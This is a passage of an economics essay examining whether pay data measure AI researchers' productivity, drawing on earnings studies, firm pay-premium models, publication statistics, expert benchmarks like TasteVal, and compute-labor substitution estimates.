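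For the invented company with 100 engineers and ten stars, treating pay ratios as ability ratios gave 300 engineer-equivalents. If each star gets 1.5 times as much done as an engineer, as in Epoch AI's example, the total is 115. If the company compresses pay as severely as Shockley's laboratories did, the total could be well above 300. All of these totals are consistent with economic theory, so choosing between them requires evidence about the researchers' work as well as their pay.

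## What happens to pay and output when the same researcher changes employer?

A researcher's ability does not change on the day she moves from a university to a company. If her pay jumps, the cause must be something else, such as the new employer's resources or its competition with rivals for staff. Records that follow people from job to job can therefore separate causes of high pay that are mixed together in a single year's payroll.

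*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for AI. It tracks the jobs, earnings, papers and patents of 42,000 AI researchers in the US from 2001 to 2021.

### Linking papers to pay

Akcigit and colleagues combined Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of academic papers, with earnings records from the US Census Bureau. These records come from state unemployment insurance systems and cover more than 95 percent of private-sector employment. A name alone rarely identifies an author, so they looked for people with the author's name who lived within 50 miles of the author's institution, then checked which of them had worked there within two years of the paper's publication. This matched 63 percent of paper-author pairs.

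They classify people as AI researchers if the field they have published in most is one of seven, including machine learning, computer vision and data science. "Academia" means universities, colleges and business schools, and "industry" means every other employer. One paper is enough to enter the sample, and the earnings records then follow the person even if she never publishes again. The sample excludes anyone who has never published, probably including many engineers at AI companies.

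The sample also extends well beyond the leading laboratories. Men in industry earned an average of $158,000 a year in 2011–2021, in 2015 dollars. Even adjusted for inflation, that is far below the $360,000 median base salary for research scientists in OpenAI's 2026 filings.

Earnings include salary, vested shares and exercised stock options, but not unexercised options or capital gains. Shares therefore count at their value when they vest, not when they are granted.

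### Twenty years of pay at the top

The table shows how much a researcher had to earn to reach the top 1 or 10 percent of her sector, in 2015 dollars.

| Threshold | 2001 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, top 1% | $595,000 | $1.94 million | × 3.3 |
| Industry, top 10% | $236,300 | $517,300 | × 2.2 |
| Academia, top 1% | $301,000 | $392,000 | × 1.3 |
| Academia, top 10% | $183,500 | $185,700 | × 1.0 |

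The pay threshold for the top 1 percent in industry was about twice the academic one in 2001 and five times in 2021. Pay also became more unequal within industry, where the top-1-percent threshold rose from 2.5 to 3.8 times the top-10-percent threshold. That ratio stayed at about 3 among industry scientists of all fields.

Rising demand is a more likely explanation for the widening pay gap between the best AI researchers and the very good ones than a widening gap in ability. If pay ratios were ability ratios, the ability ratio between these two groups would have grown by half in twenty years, while nothing similar happened in other sciences. Akcigit and colleagues note that top pay rose sharply after 2012, when companies learned from the image-recognition program AlexNet how much they could gain from large neural networks. This timing fits the superstar effect.

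The data end before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and Meta's 2025 recruiting campaign. The 2021 threshold of $1.94 million is also a small fraction of the $30 million or more a year that Epoch AI estimates today's best-paid researchers earn. The study therefore cannot show whether the newest pay gaps have the same causes.

### Pay by sex and birthplace

Women in industry averaged $113,000 a year in 2011–2021, 28 percent less than men. The gap in academia was 17 percent. Because the Bureau of Labor Statistics groups workers partly by sex, its method would treat the industry gap as a difference in productivity and count each woman as 0.72 of a man. If a company with 1,000 researchers replaced 200 men with 200 equally able women, its measured labor would fall by the equivalent of about 57 men.

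Some of the gap may reflect seniority, because these averages do not control for age, job or employer. That is a reason to group researchers by job level and experience rather than by sex. Even then, the index would understate the labor of women whose employers had placed them at too low a level.

Average pay in industry also varied by region of birth, from $122,000 to $198,000 in 2011–2021, and US-born researchers earned less than several foreign-born groups. Employers may sponsor visas mainly for candidates they rate highly, which would make foreign-born researchers an unusually able group. Foreign-born researchers may also be more likely to work for companies, or in cities, that pay everyone more. Only the first explanation would reflect a difference in researcher quality, and simple averages can't separate the two.

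The answer affects measured growth because the mix of birthplaces has changed. The US-born share of AI researchers in industry fell from 51 percent in 2001–2010 to 45 percent in 2011–2021, mainly because more came from China and India. An index with separate groups for each birthplace would count part of this shift as a rise in quality. The pay differences are another reason not to generalize from visa-based samples to a company's whole staff.

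### Following people who leave universities

Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left academia for industry with researchers of the same age and field who moved between academic employers. People who change jobs usually get a raise, so a comparison with those who stayed at their universities would exaggerate how much industry adds to pay. The first group included only researchers who spent at least four years in academia before the move and four in industry after it. The study also dropped the year before each move, when searching for a job can temporarily lower earnings. The moves took place between 2004 and 2018.

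The next table gives the results three years after the move. The confidence intervals follow from the study's standard errors.

| Outcome | Leavers' average before the move | Change relative to academic movers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | see below | +63% | +54% to +73% |
| Papers per year | 2.09 | −65% | −71% to −57% |
| Patents per year | 0.06 | +530% | about +120% to +1,700% |

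Relative pay rose by 34 percent in the year of the move. A researcher's ability could hardly rise by a third so quickly, so most of this jump must reflect the new job. The gain grew to 63 percent by the third year. Learning on the job may explain some of the later growth, and so may equity, because shares enter the earnings records only as they vest.

The same comparison for scientists in all fields shows a 23 percent gain, so how much a researcher gains by leaving a university depends heavily on how much companies want people in her field at the time.

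However, part of the 63 percent reflects the leavers' low pay before they moved, rather than a premium that companies pay for the same work. The leavers had earned 37 percent less on average than the academic movers, so a relative gain of 63 percent would bring the two groups roughly level. Many leavers were probably doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers on low training pay. Researchers under 40 left academia about six times as often as older ones. Matching on age helps, but a 30-year-old finishing a doctorate may still differ from a 30-year-old moving between two professorships.

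The leavers also published less beforehand than the academic movers, who averaged 3.39 papers a year. Publication records therefore don't suggest that companies were taking the most productive people, though companies may look for skills that paper counts don't measure.

The change in output is even harder to interpret. The 530 percent rise in patents starts from almost nothing. For the average leaver, the estimates imply about 1.35 fewer papers and 0.32 more patents a year, or roughly four papers lost for each patent gained. Companies may also keep their best results secret, which would then appear in neither count. The move changes what researchers produce, but we cannot tell from these data whether they produce more research in total.

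### Does compute make the same person more productive?

A defender of pay data could reply that companies pay researchers more because they achieve more there. A university researcher with a few graphics processors (GPUs, the chips most AI research runs on) may have good ideas that she can't test. If a company gives her thousands, her marginal product rises at once, although her ability is unchanged. Her higher pay would then correctly measure what she adds in the new job.

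The best evidence that compute raises output comes from *Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024), which studied 711 projects that applied for time on publicly funded US supercomputers. A committee judged how much computing each project needed, and administrators then cut every award by a formula because demand exceeded supply. Projects with similar needs therefore received different amounts for reasons unrelated to their quality. A 10 percent larger allocation led to 15 percent more papers. Researchers also turned to newer and less popular topics, and their work received fewer citations.

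Evidence from AI is weaker because nobody assigned the compute at random. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models and found that institutions with more compute tended to publish more papers and receive more citations per paper. But better-known institutions may also attract better researchers.

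*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found only a small link between GPU capability and citations. The study collected 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among papers that reported their hardware, ten times as much GPU capability was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in citation rank, compared with papers on the same topic from the same year. The 20 percent of papers with the most GPU capability had 84 to 90 percent of the total capability but received 27 to 32 percent of citations.

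These findings are compatible if compute mainly increases how much research people do, rather than how many citations each paper gets. But the typical paper in Hao and colleagues' data used four GPUs, so none of this shows what happens when one person gains influence over a billion-dollar budget.

The reply is plausible, but it makes pay a measure of the researcher and her equipment together, which causes a problem when researchers change sectors. Suppose a study of all US AI research puts university and company researchers in separate groups and weights each group by pay. Every move from a university to a company raises the study's labor total, even though the number of researchers stays the same. If the extra output comes from compute, which the study already includes as a separate input, the study counts the same gain twice.

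Employers may also pay more for reasons unrelated to output. BFI's *Where Have All the “Creative Talents” Gone?* (2023) summarizes earlier work by Akcigit and Goldschlag on more than 760,000 US inventors. Inventors hired by large established firms gained 12.6 percent more in earnings than inventors hired by young firms, but their innovative output fell by 6 to 11 percent. In the economists' model, an established firm hires inventors partly to stop them from helping a competitor displace it.

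Compute cannot easily explain this result, since the better-paid inventors produced less. The result may not apply to every AI company, though. In the study of AI researchers, Akcigit and colleagues define an incumbent as a firm at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees, so OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to count as incumbents.

### Splitting pay into a person part and a firm part

Economists have a standard method for removing the employer's contribution from pay. John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis introduced it in 1999, and Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2026), in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects*, explain how it works. The model is

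ln wᵢₜ = αᵢ + ψⱼ + βXᵢₜ + uᵢₜ

Here wᵢₜ is the pay of person i in year t, αᵢ is the part of pay that the person takes to every job, and ψⱼ is the part that comes from employer j, called the firm pay premium. Xᵢₜ covers measured traits such as experience, and uᵢₜ is everything temporary, including luck.

Because the model uses logarithms, a firm's premium is the same percentage for everyone. Suppose one researcher moves from company A to company B and her pay rises from $1 million to $1.2 million, while another moves from B to A and his pay falls from $600,000 to $500,000. Both moves imply that B pays 20 percent more for the same person. An analyst comparing the companies would treat $1.2 million at B as equal to $1 million at A.

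If nobody moves between A and B, moves between each of them and a third company can link them. The premium at a company that nobody joins or leaves can't be measured, because high pay there could equally come from generous pay policy or from better staff.

Results for the whole economy are fairly encouraging for using pay to measure worker quality. The *Online Appendix for Rising Top, Falling Bottom*, which uses the same Census earnings data, attributes 42 percent of the variation in US pay in 2012–2018 to differences between firms, but only 7.9 percent to the firm premium alone. Most of the difference between firms arose because people who would earn a lot anywhere tend to work together, often at firms that also pay a premium. But the part of pay that follows a worker between firms can reflect bargaining skill or reputation as well as productivity.

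Estimates of how much of the variation in pay is due to employers are too high when few people change jobs. Suppose two companies pay identically, but luck moves each job-changer's pay up or down by about 50 percent. With 100 movers, the estimated premium for working at one company instead of the other is typically off by about 5 percent. With four movers, it is off by about 25 percent, and this error would be counted as a real difference between the companies. Bonhomme and colleagues describe data from five countries in which firm premiums appeared to explain 12 to 24 percent of the variation in pay, but only 5 to 17 percent after a correction for this bias.

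*Industry Wage Differentials* (Card, Rothstein and Yi, 2024) found that raw pay gaps between industries overstate how much the industry itself affects pay, because some industries employ people who would earn more anywhere. Estimates based on people who switch industries understate this effect, because someone entering a better-paying industry has typically left one of the best-paying firms in the old industry for one of the worse-paying firms in the new one. If researchers who leave academia follow the same pattern, their pay gains understate the difference in pay between a typical university and a typical company.

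### What the method would need at AI companies

An analyst would need several years of total pay for each person, across jobs at different companies, with equity valued the same way throughout. If equity were valued at vesting, a surge in one company's share price would look like a rise in its pay premium. The analyst would also need many moves between the companies, preferably in both directions. Reported moves between particular AI companies often involve only ten or twenty people, though moves through large employers such as Google could help connect the companies.

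More data would not fix the assumptions that AI hiring seems to violate:

- **Moves must be unrelated to temporary changes in pay.** A company may recruit someone just after a breakthrough has raised her market value. The method would attribute the resulting raise to the new employer.
- **Past employers must not affect current pay.** They do if a recruit asks for compensation for the unvested shares she leaves behind.
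- **Each company must offer everyone the same percentage premium.** Meta's largest offers in 2025 went to a small number of people.

The assumption that an employer pays every worker the same premium can fail in ordinary jobs too. Bonhomme and colleagues cite research showing that men and women receive different premiums at the same firm, so employers' pay policies may also contribute to the pay gap between male and female AI researchers. In Swedish data, the model still described overall pay variation reasonably well, although all three of its assumptions failed to some extent.

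Even a perfect estimate of a company's pay premium would correct only comparisons between companies. If one company pays an engineer $0.5 million and a star $10 million, removing a 25 percent premium leaves $0.4 million and $8 million, so the star still appears to be worth 20 engineers.

Extending the study past 2021 could supply some of the missing pay histories, but the Census records cover only US jobs, and the Bureau's confidentiality rules prohibit releasing results for very small groups. The definition of an AI researcher would also need to change. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Google and Anthropic have hired economics professors and that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is joining OpenAI's safety division. A study that selects people by their main field of publication would probably miss all of them.

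## Do a few top researchers account for most of the research?

A small minority of scientists write a large part of the published literature, and a few people at each AI company probably choose many of its largest experiments. Neither fact shows that a few people do most of the research. Publication counts exaggerate differences between scientists, and the main published estimate of the skill gap among AI researchers suggests a modest gap and rests largely on judgment. But even a modest gap can matter a great deal when one person directs other people's work.

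### Counting papers

In 1926, the statistician Alfred Lotka counted how many papers chemists and physicists had published and found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there were about 25 with two, 11 with three, and one with ten. Under this rule, about 60 percent of authors publish only once.

Under Lotka's law, the top authors' share of all papers depends on the most papers any one author writes. If nobody writes more than 100, the most productive 1 percent of authors write about 19 percent of the total. If the limit is 1,000, they write about 38 percent. The share therefore depends mostly on a handful of extremely prolific authors.

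William Shockley, whose 1957 study compared researchers' pay with their output, found that publications in research laboratories followed a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. He suggested that a scientist needs eight abilities to publish:

- finding a good problem
- working on it
- recognizing a worthwhile result
- knowing when to stop
- writing well
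- learning from criticism
- submitting the paper
- persisting with revisions

If output is the product of all eight skills, someone who is 50 percent better at each will publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸). The logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent quantities tend toward a bell curve, so multiplying skills produces a lognormal distribution of output.

Epoch AI applies the same reasoning to AI researchers, who may differ in how well they coordinate large clusters of chips, do research engineering, or invent algorithms. But Shockley's explanation works best for scientists who do every step themselves, and in a company these skills can belong to different people. If eight specialists are each 50 percent better than average at one of Shockley's steps, and each handles only that step, their papers could have the same 26-fold advantage.

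In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) argued that extreme inequality in performance is normal in many kinds of work. In most of their 198 samples, which covered more than 630,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, a power law (the family of curves that includes Lotka's) fitted performance better than a bell curve. Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied in 2014 that many of the samples used measures that produce skewed results by design, such as counts of rare achievements. For researchers, for example, O'Boyle and Aguinis had counted only papers in each field's leading journals.

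When successes are rare, chance alone can make some researchers look like stars. Suppose all researchers are equally able and publish an average of half a paper per decade in a leading journal. In a given decade, about 61 percent will publish no such papers, 30 percent will publish one, and 9 percent will publish two or more. That last group will have written about 39 percent of the papers. Aguinis and two colleagues reported in 2017 that pure power laws were uncommon, and that extreme performers were usually rarer than a power law predicts.

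Citations are even more concentrated in some respects. Nielsen and Andersen found in 2021 that the most-cited 1 percent of scientists received 21 percent of citations in 2015, up from 14 percent in 2000. But scientists often cite a paper because it is already well known, so a small early advantage in citations can grow without any further difference in quality.

### Sharing credit in large teams

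Papers from AI companies often have too many authors for an outsider to tell who did what. Google's 2023 report on its Gemini models lists more than a thousand. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, has only eight authors, but it states that they contributed equally and are listed in random order.

The method of dividing credit among coauthors can reverse a ranking of researchers. Suppose one researcher joins ten papers with 100 authors each, and another writes two papers alone. If every author gets full credit, the first has five times as many papers as the second. If authors split the credit equally, the first has a tenth of a paper and the second has two, so the second is 20 times as productive. Full credit inflates the output of people in large teams, while equal division understates the output of anyone who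 did far more than an equal share of the work.

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, offers a clearer record of separate contributions. Entrants try to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, report that 77 records since May 2024 cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, an average reduction of 4.4 percent per record.

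Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, was one of the most original contributions and cut the time by 21 percent. On a logarithmic scale, which gives equal weight to equal percentage cuts, that is about five times the average contribution but less than 7 percent of the total progress. Two other records came from importing existing techniques, which made larger cuts of 32 and 30 percent. An analyst would have to decide whether to credit the person who imported each technique or the people who invented it.

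Developers have since used Muon outside the competition to train much larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, and it is now part of the standard software library PyTorch. Its inventors could therefore account for a larger share of progress across the industry than of progress in the speedrun, but the competition's records cover only the speedrun.

### How unequal would researchers have to be?

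If researchers' output follows a lognormal distribution, its inequality depends only on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of output. A researcher at the 99th percentile produces e^(2.33σ) times as much as the median researcher. The top 1 percent produce a fraction Φ(σ − 2.33) of all output, where Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution below z.

| σ | 99th percentile compared with the median | Share produced by the top 1% | People who produce half the total |
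|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 times | 3% | top 31% |
| 1 | 10 times | 9% | top 16% |
| 2 | 105 times | 37% | top 2% |

Even if a researcher at the 99th percentile is ten times as productive as the median, the top 1 percent do less than a tenth of the work. In a company of 1,000 researchers, about 160 people would produce half of the total. For a couple of dozen people to produce half, σ would have to be about 2, and a researcher at the 99th percentile would have to be about 100 times as productive as the median.

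The table assumes that the company's output is the sum of what its members produce. That assumption is reasonable for scientists who write separate papers, but much less so for people who share compute and build one model.

### Testing researchers' skill

A more direct approach is to give researchers the same problem and resources. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, did this in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. About 18 percent of the attempts scored zero, while 24 percent matched or beat a strong reference solution.

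These results show that qualified people can score very differently after a day's work, but we can't use them to calculate how many times better one expert is than another. A ratio to a score of zero is meaningless, and some experts may have known more about their particular task. RE-Bench also tested programming and research judgment together.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) separated the two skills. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, and assigned at least two to each of eight AI research problems. The experts designed experiments and interpreted the results without AI, while an AI coding agent did all the programming. Each expert could use one H100, a high-end AI chip, for 40 hours.

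Jaffe and Sherburn report "a large variance in human performance" but don't put a number on it. Their sample was also too small to measure differences in ability precisely. Only about three experts worked on each problem and each made one attempt, so skill, luck and familiarity with the problem all affected the gaps between them.

The study used the best human attempt on each problem as its baseline. If experts' efficiency is lognormal, the best of three experts is typically about 1.5 times as efficient as the median expert when σ = 0.5, and 2.3 times when σ = 1. The baseline is therefore above the typical expert by an unknown amount, but it does not represent the best researcher at a leading company.

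TasteVal also shows how much the size of a skill gap can depend on how it is measured. Its results for AI models, which made six attempts per problem, use two measures, the quality of the final results and the amount of computing each participant needed to reach the same result.

| Model | Final result, best human = 1 | Compute efficiency, best human = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
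| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.14 | 2.30 |

The best humans beat Opus 4.5 by a factor of 2.7 on final results and about 8 on efficiency. Opus 5.5's results were only 14 percent better than the humans', but it was 2.3 times as efficient. Small improvements near the end of a project can take many experiments, so someone who reaches the same result sooner may use far less compute. The gap between two human researchers could likewise look small or large depending on whether it is measured by final results or efficiency.

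Some of the skill that TasteVal measures may be easy to teach. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Experts also usually changed one thing per experiment. A company could train junior staff in both habits, which would narrow the gap without new hiring.

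However, TasteVal leaves out the skills in which leading scientists may differ most. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, so nobody had to decide what was worth studying. They classified 20 percent of the experts' final submissions as following an existing recipe, 72 percent as combining published methods, 8 percent as modifying a published method, and none as a new invention. TasteVal therefore provides little evidence on whether a few people are much more likely than others to invent something like the transformer.

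### An estimate of research taste

Forecasts of how much AI could speed up research need a figure for these differences. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes one in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The group defines research taste broadly, as skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them.

The model assumes that human research taste is lognormal and that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, roughly the best of 1,000, gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. This implies a σ of about 0.42. The top 1 percent of researchers would then account for a little under 3 percent of the total taste, and the top third would account for half.

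The 3.7 figure was not measured. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's values are grounded in data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses". Jaffe and Sherburn also note that forecasters have so far relied on expert judgment to set values for research taste. The AI Futures Project's survey of 12 people gave some support to the assumed shape of the distribution between the median and the top, but so few opinions are weak evidence about how wide it is.

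If σ were 1 instead of 0.42, the best researcher in 1,000 would be about 22 times as good as the median. A σ of 1 fits the publication record better than it fits the AI Futures Project's estimate, but publication counts depend on persistence, funding and the number of assistants as well as taste. The lower estimate is more plausible for the value of one well-defined experiment, though σ could be considerably higher for a scientist's whole career.

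### What happens when leading scientists disappear?

If a few people produced most of a field's progress, losing them should cause a visible decline. Ordinary departures are a poor test because scientists may leave when a project is already failing. Economists have therefore studied scientists who died unexpectedly or were forced out by a government.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 leading life scientists who died while still active. After these deaths, their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. For a scientist with 50 similarly productive collaborators, this would equal losing the output of 2.5 to 4 of them, in addition to the scientist's own work. These scientists therefore contributed more than their own papers, but most of their collaborators' output continued without them.

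A later study by Azoulay and other colleagues found that after a star died, collaborators published less in the star's field, but scientists who had never worked with the star published more. These scientists' papers were also unusually likely to become highly cited. The stars may have discouraged newcomers or kept their fields focused on one approach. If so, a star's share of the published work overstates how much research the field would lose without that person.

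Fabian Waldinger studied the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their jobs did not become less productive when their departments lost excellent colleagues. But doctoral students in departments that lost strong professors had worse careers, and the departments produced less research for decades, partly because they hired weaker scientists afterward.

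These findings are consistent if leading scientists matter more for training and recruitment than for the daily work of established colleagues. In that case, a study that follows a laboratory for only a year after a leading scientist leaves could miss most of the effect. But AI companies may recover faster than German universities did, because they can offer replacements very high pay.

### Departures from AI companies

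The evidence from AI companies is only suggestive, and none of it is comparable to these studies. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left Google by 2023. Google released a popular chatbot later than OpenAI did, but it is still one of the leading AI companies. One of the eight, Noam Shazeer, returned in 2024. OpenAI lost Ilya Sutskever and Alec Radford in 2024, but its GPT-6 Astra later scored above the human baseline on TasteVal.

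The founding of Anthropic is better evidence that a few people are important. Its seven founders had worked at OpenAI, and within a few years their company was building models that rivaled OpenAI's. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has the highest score on TasteVal. But Anthropic also hired thousands of people and raised enough money to buy vast amounts of compute, so the founders' research alone can't explain its success. Other companies with famous founders did less well. Inflection AI, whose founders included a co-founder of DeepMind, lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024, about two years after it started.

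As with Andrew Tulloch's departure from Meta, nobody can observe what these companies would have achieved if the people had stayed. Companies can also keep using the ideas of researchers who leave, as Google could with the transformer and OpenAI could with methods that Sutskever and Radford had helped develop. The company may lose discoveries it would have made later, but a rival may make them instead. A departure can therefore hurt one company badly while hardly changing progress across the industry.

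### When contributions do not add up

Limited compute can give a small group a large influence even if its members are only moderately better than their colleagues. The AI Futures Project's model averages taste across a company's researchers, as if each chose the same number of experiments. In practice, senior researchers may control many more experiments than junior ones.

If the best researcher in 1,000 is 3.7 times as good as the median, as estimated in the model, then the top 1 percent have about 3.1 times the median researcher's taste on average, and everyone else has about 1.07 times. The top group accounts for about 3 percent of the value if it chooses 1 percent of the experiments and 74 percent if it chooses half, so the concentration comes mostly from how the company allocates compute.

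If the company lost this group and people from the other 99 percent chose those experiments instead, the total value would fall by about half. The loss would be less than 74 percent because the replacements would also find something useful.

Good choices also save time. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that more chips let a company run more experiments at once, while more time lets it learn from one round of experiments before designing the next. A researcher who reaches an answer in three rounds instead of six may be hard to replace with two people who each need six. This matters most for large training runs, where each round can take weeks.

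### Researchers who find the same ideas

Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model describes another way contributions overlap. A human and a robot pick apples from the same tree, where the apples are possible improvements to an algorithm and the robot is an AI agent. The robot works quickly but can reach only the lower branches, so its progress slows as it clears them. Only the human can find the hardest improvements.

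The same mathematics can describe ordinary and star researchers. Let λ be the share of ideas that ordinary researchers can find, and suppose that stars can find all of them. With m ordinary researchers and s stars, each searching at rate r, the share of ideas that remains undiscovered is

λe^(−r(m+s)) + (1−λ)e^(−rs)

The first term covers the easier ideas, which everyone can find, and the second covers the harder ones, which only stars can find. As an example with invented values, suppose λ is 0.8 and r is 0.3.

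| Team | Share of ideas found |
|---|---|
| 1 ordinary researcher | 21% |
| 1 star | 26% |
| 10 ordinary researchers | 76% |
| 11 ordinary researchers | 77% |
| 20 ordinary researchers | 80% |
| 10 ordinary researchers and 1 star | 82% |

Working alone, the star finds only 1.25 times as much as an ordinary researcher. But adding the star to a team of ten contributes about six times as much as adding an eleventh ordinary researcher, and more than adding ten ordinary researchers. The star's relative value rises because the team has already found most of the easier ideas.

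The star's share of the research depends on how it is measured. Without the star, the mixed team would find 6 percentage points less, or 8 percent of its total. Working alone, the star would find 26 percent of all ideas, or 32 percent of the team's total. Cunningham and Shetty show that these stand-alone values overlap. Here the ten ordinary researchers would find 76 percent by themselves and the star 26 percent, which adds up to 102 percent, but together they find only 82 percent.

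Their model makes two simplifications that affect the comparison. It assumes that people search independently, but colleagues can agree to study different things, which would make additional ordinary researchers more useful. It also assumes that one discovery does not create opportunities for others. In the nanoGPT speedrun, one contestant made an improvement by adapting a design from computer vision, and later contestants kept building on it. The equation therefore understates the contribution of a star who opens up a new area, because it leaves out the star's part in later ideas, including some that ordinary researchers will find.

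### Teams that depend on their weakest member

Some research projects fail if any part fails. The economist Michael Kremer analyzed this kind of work in his 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A large training run is similar because a serious error in the data, the code or the management of the chips can ruin it.

Suppose a run needs ten people to do ten different jobs, and each has a 95 percent chance of doing theirs correctly. The run succeeds 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). Replacing one person with someone who never makes a mistake raises this to 63 percent, while replacing one with someone who succeeds only 60 percent of the time lowers it to 38 percent. In this team, avoiding a weak member matters much more than hiring a perfect one.

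If all ten people have a 99 percent chance of success, the run succeeds 90 percent of the time. Each person is only about 4 percent more reliable than before, but the team succeeds 1.5 times as often. No individual deserves credit for the whole improvement, because each person's reliability matters more when the others are reliable too. A company could therefore have a large advantage over its rivals without employing anyone who is individually extraordinary.

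### How strong is the case for dominance?

The best argument that a few top researchers account for most of the research is that their choices affect everyone else's work. They pick research directions, allocate scarce compute and sometimes invent methods that the whole industry adopts. In the compute example, a group with about three times the typical researcher's taste could account for most of the useful results if it controlled half of the experiments. Publication counts and tests of short tasks would not measure this influence.

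However, companies need many people to turn a good choice into a working model, and the people making those choices often have capable substitutes. Research continued after the deaths of leading life scientists, and Google and OpenAI have stayed among the leading AI companies after losing some of their most famous researchers. The estimated 3.7-fold gap in taste is also far too small for a couple of dozen people to produce half of a 1,000-person company's output through their own work.

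A few people plausibly determine much of a company's research direction, but it is implausible that they supply most of its effective labor. The evidence is weakest for rare inventions, where one success can outweigh years of ordinary progress and nobody has a good way to separate ability from luck.

AI tools may also change how much top researchers contribute relative to others. Opus 5.5 was more efficient than the best expert attempts on TasteVal at about a thirtieth of the cost, so an ordinary researcher can now get better help with experimental design than many experts could provide. This should narrow the gap between researchers on well-defined problems. Epoch AI expects superstars' earnings to rise further, because people with strong research intuition and management experience will gain the most from directing many AI agents. Both could happen if AI makes good experiments easier to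 design but gives more power to whoever decides which problems the agents work on.

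## What happens when pay data are used to estimate research input?

An estimate of research input can use pay as the price of labor, as the weight on each group of workers, or as the divisor for total spending. Errors in pay data affect the estimate differently in each case. Whitfill and Wu used pay as a price. Plausible errors in the pay data would change their main result by about a fifth, whereas a different assumption about compute reverses the result.

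### From company choices to an elasticity

Whitfill and Wu asked whether a shortage of compute would prevent AI systems from rapidly improving themselves. If AI systems learned to do everything human researchers do, research labor would become abundant, but the number of chips would stay the same for a while. Whether research then sped up would depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily companies switch between labor and compute when their relative price changes. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

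The study combines research compute K and human labor H into research effort F:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute. For example, if the weights are equal and labor rises from one unit to 1,000 while compute stays at one unit, research effort rises about 330-fold when σ is 2.58, twofold when σ is 0.5, and not at all when σ is 0.

Nobody outside the companies can observe F, so Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from what companies bought. If a company minimizes its costs, the ratio of the two inputs' prices equals the ratio of their marginal products. With w for pay and r for the price of compute, the formula for F gives

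w/r = [(1−γ)/γ] × (K/H)^(1/σ)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the equation they estimated:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + σ ln(γ/(1−γ))

The last term is a constant, so σ is the slope of a line that relates compute per employee to the relative price of labor. If pay rises by 10 percent relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 28 percent more compute per employee, σ is about 2.58.

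### Where the pay figures came from

The data run through 2024, starting in 2016 for OpenAI, 2014 for Google DeepMind, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese company DeepSeek. The regression uses 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although these periods add up to 25.

For DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, about half of the observations, Whitfill and Wu calculated pay from company accounts by dividing total spending on staff by headcount. For the rest, they estimated the pay of mid-level scientific researchers from job adverts, H-1B records, the salary sites Levels.fyi and Glassdoor, the Chinese recruitment site BOSS Zhipin and news reports. These sources mostly give salaries, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that salary is 40 percent of total compensation.

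If base salary were always 30 percent of total pay, or always 60 percent, instead of the assumed 40 percent, the estimate of σ would not change. Multiplying every pay figure by the same number adds a constant to its logarithm, which moves the line up or down without changing its slope. A share that changes over time alters the slope. OpenAI's median base salary in 2026, $285,000, is about 16 percent of the sum of that salary and the company's reported average stock award. If the share had already fallen to 16 percent by 2024, total pay that year would have been 2.5 times what the 40 percent assumption implies.

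The change of data source could also make the pay series jump in 2019 even if nobody got a raise. The earlier figures, from OpenAI's accounts, are averages across all staff, while the later ones are for researchers at one level. The regression gives each company its own constant, which removes lasting differences between companies but not a jump within one company's data.

The compute figures are rougher still. Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute that year and final training runs used 10 percent. That makes the ratio 9 instead of 1/3, though the two sources may define "training" differently. Again, using the wrong ratio distorts the slope if the true ratio changes, but not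 if it is constant.

### Two opposite answers from the same data

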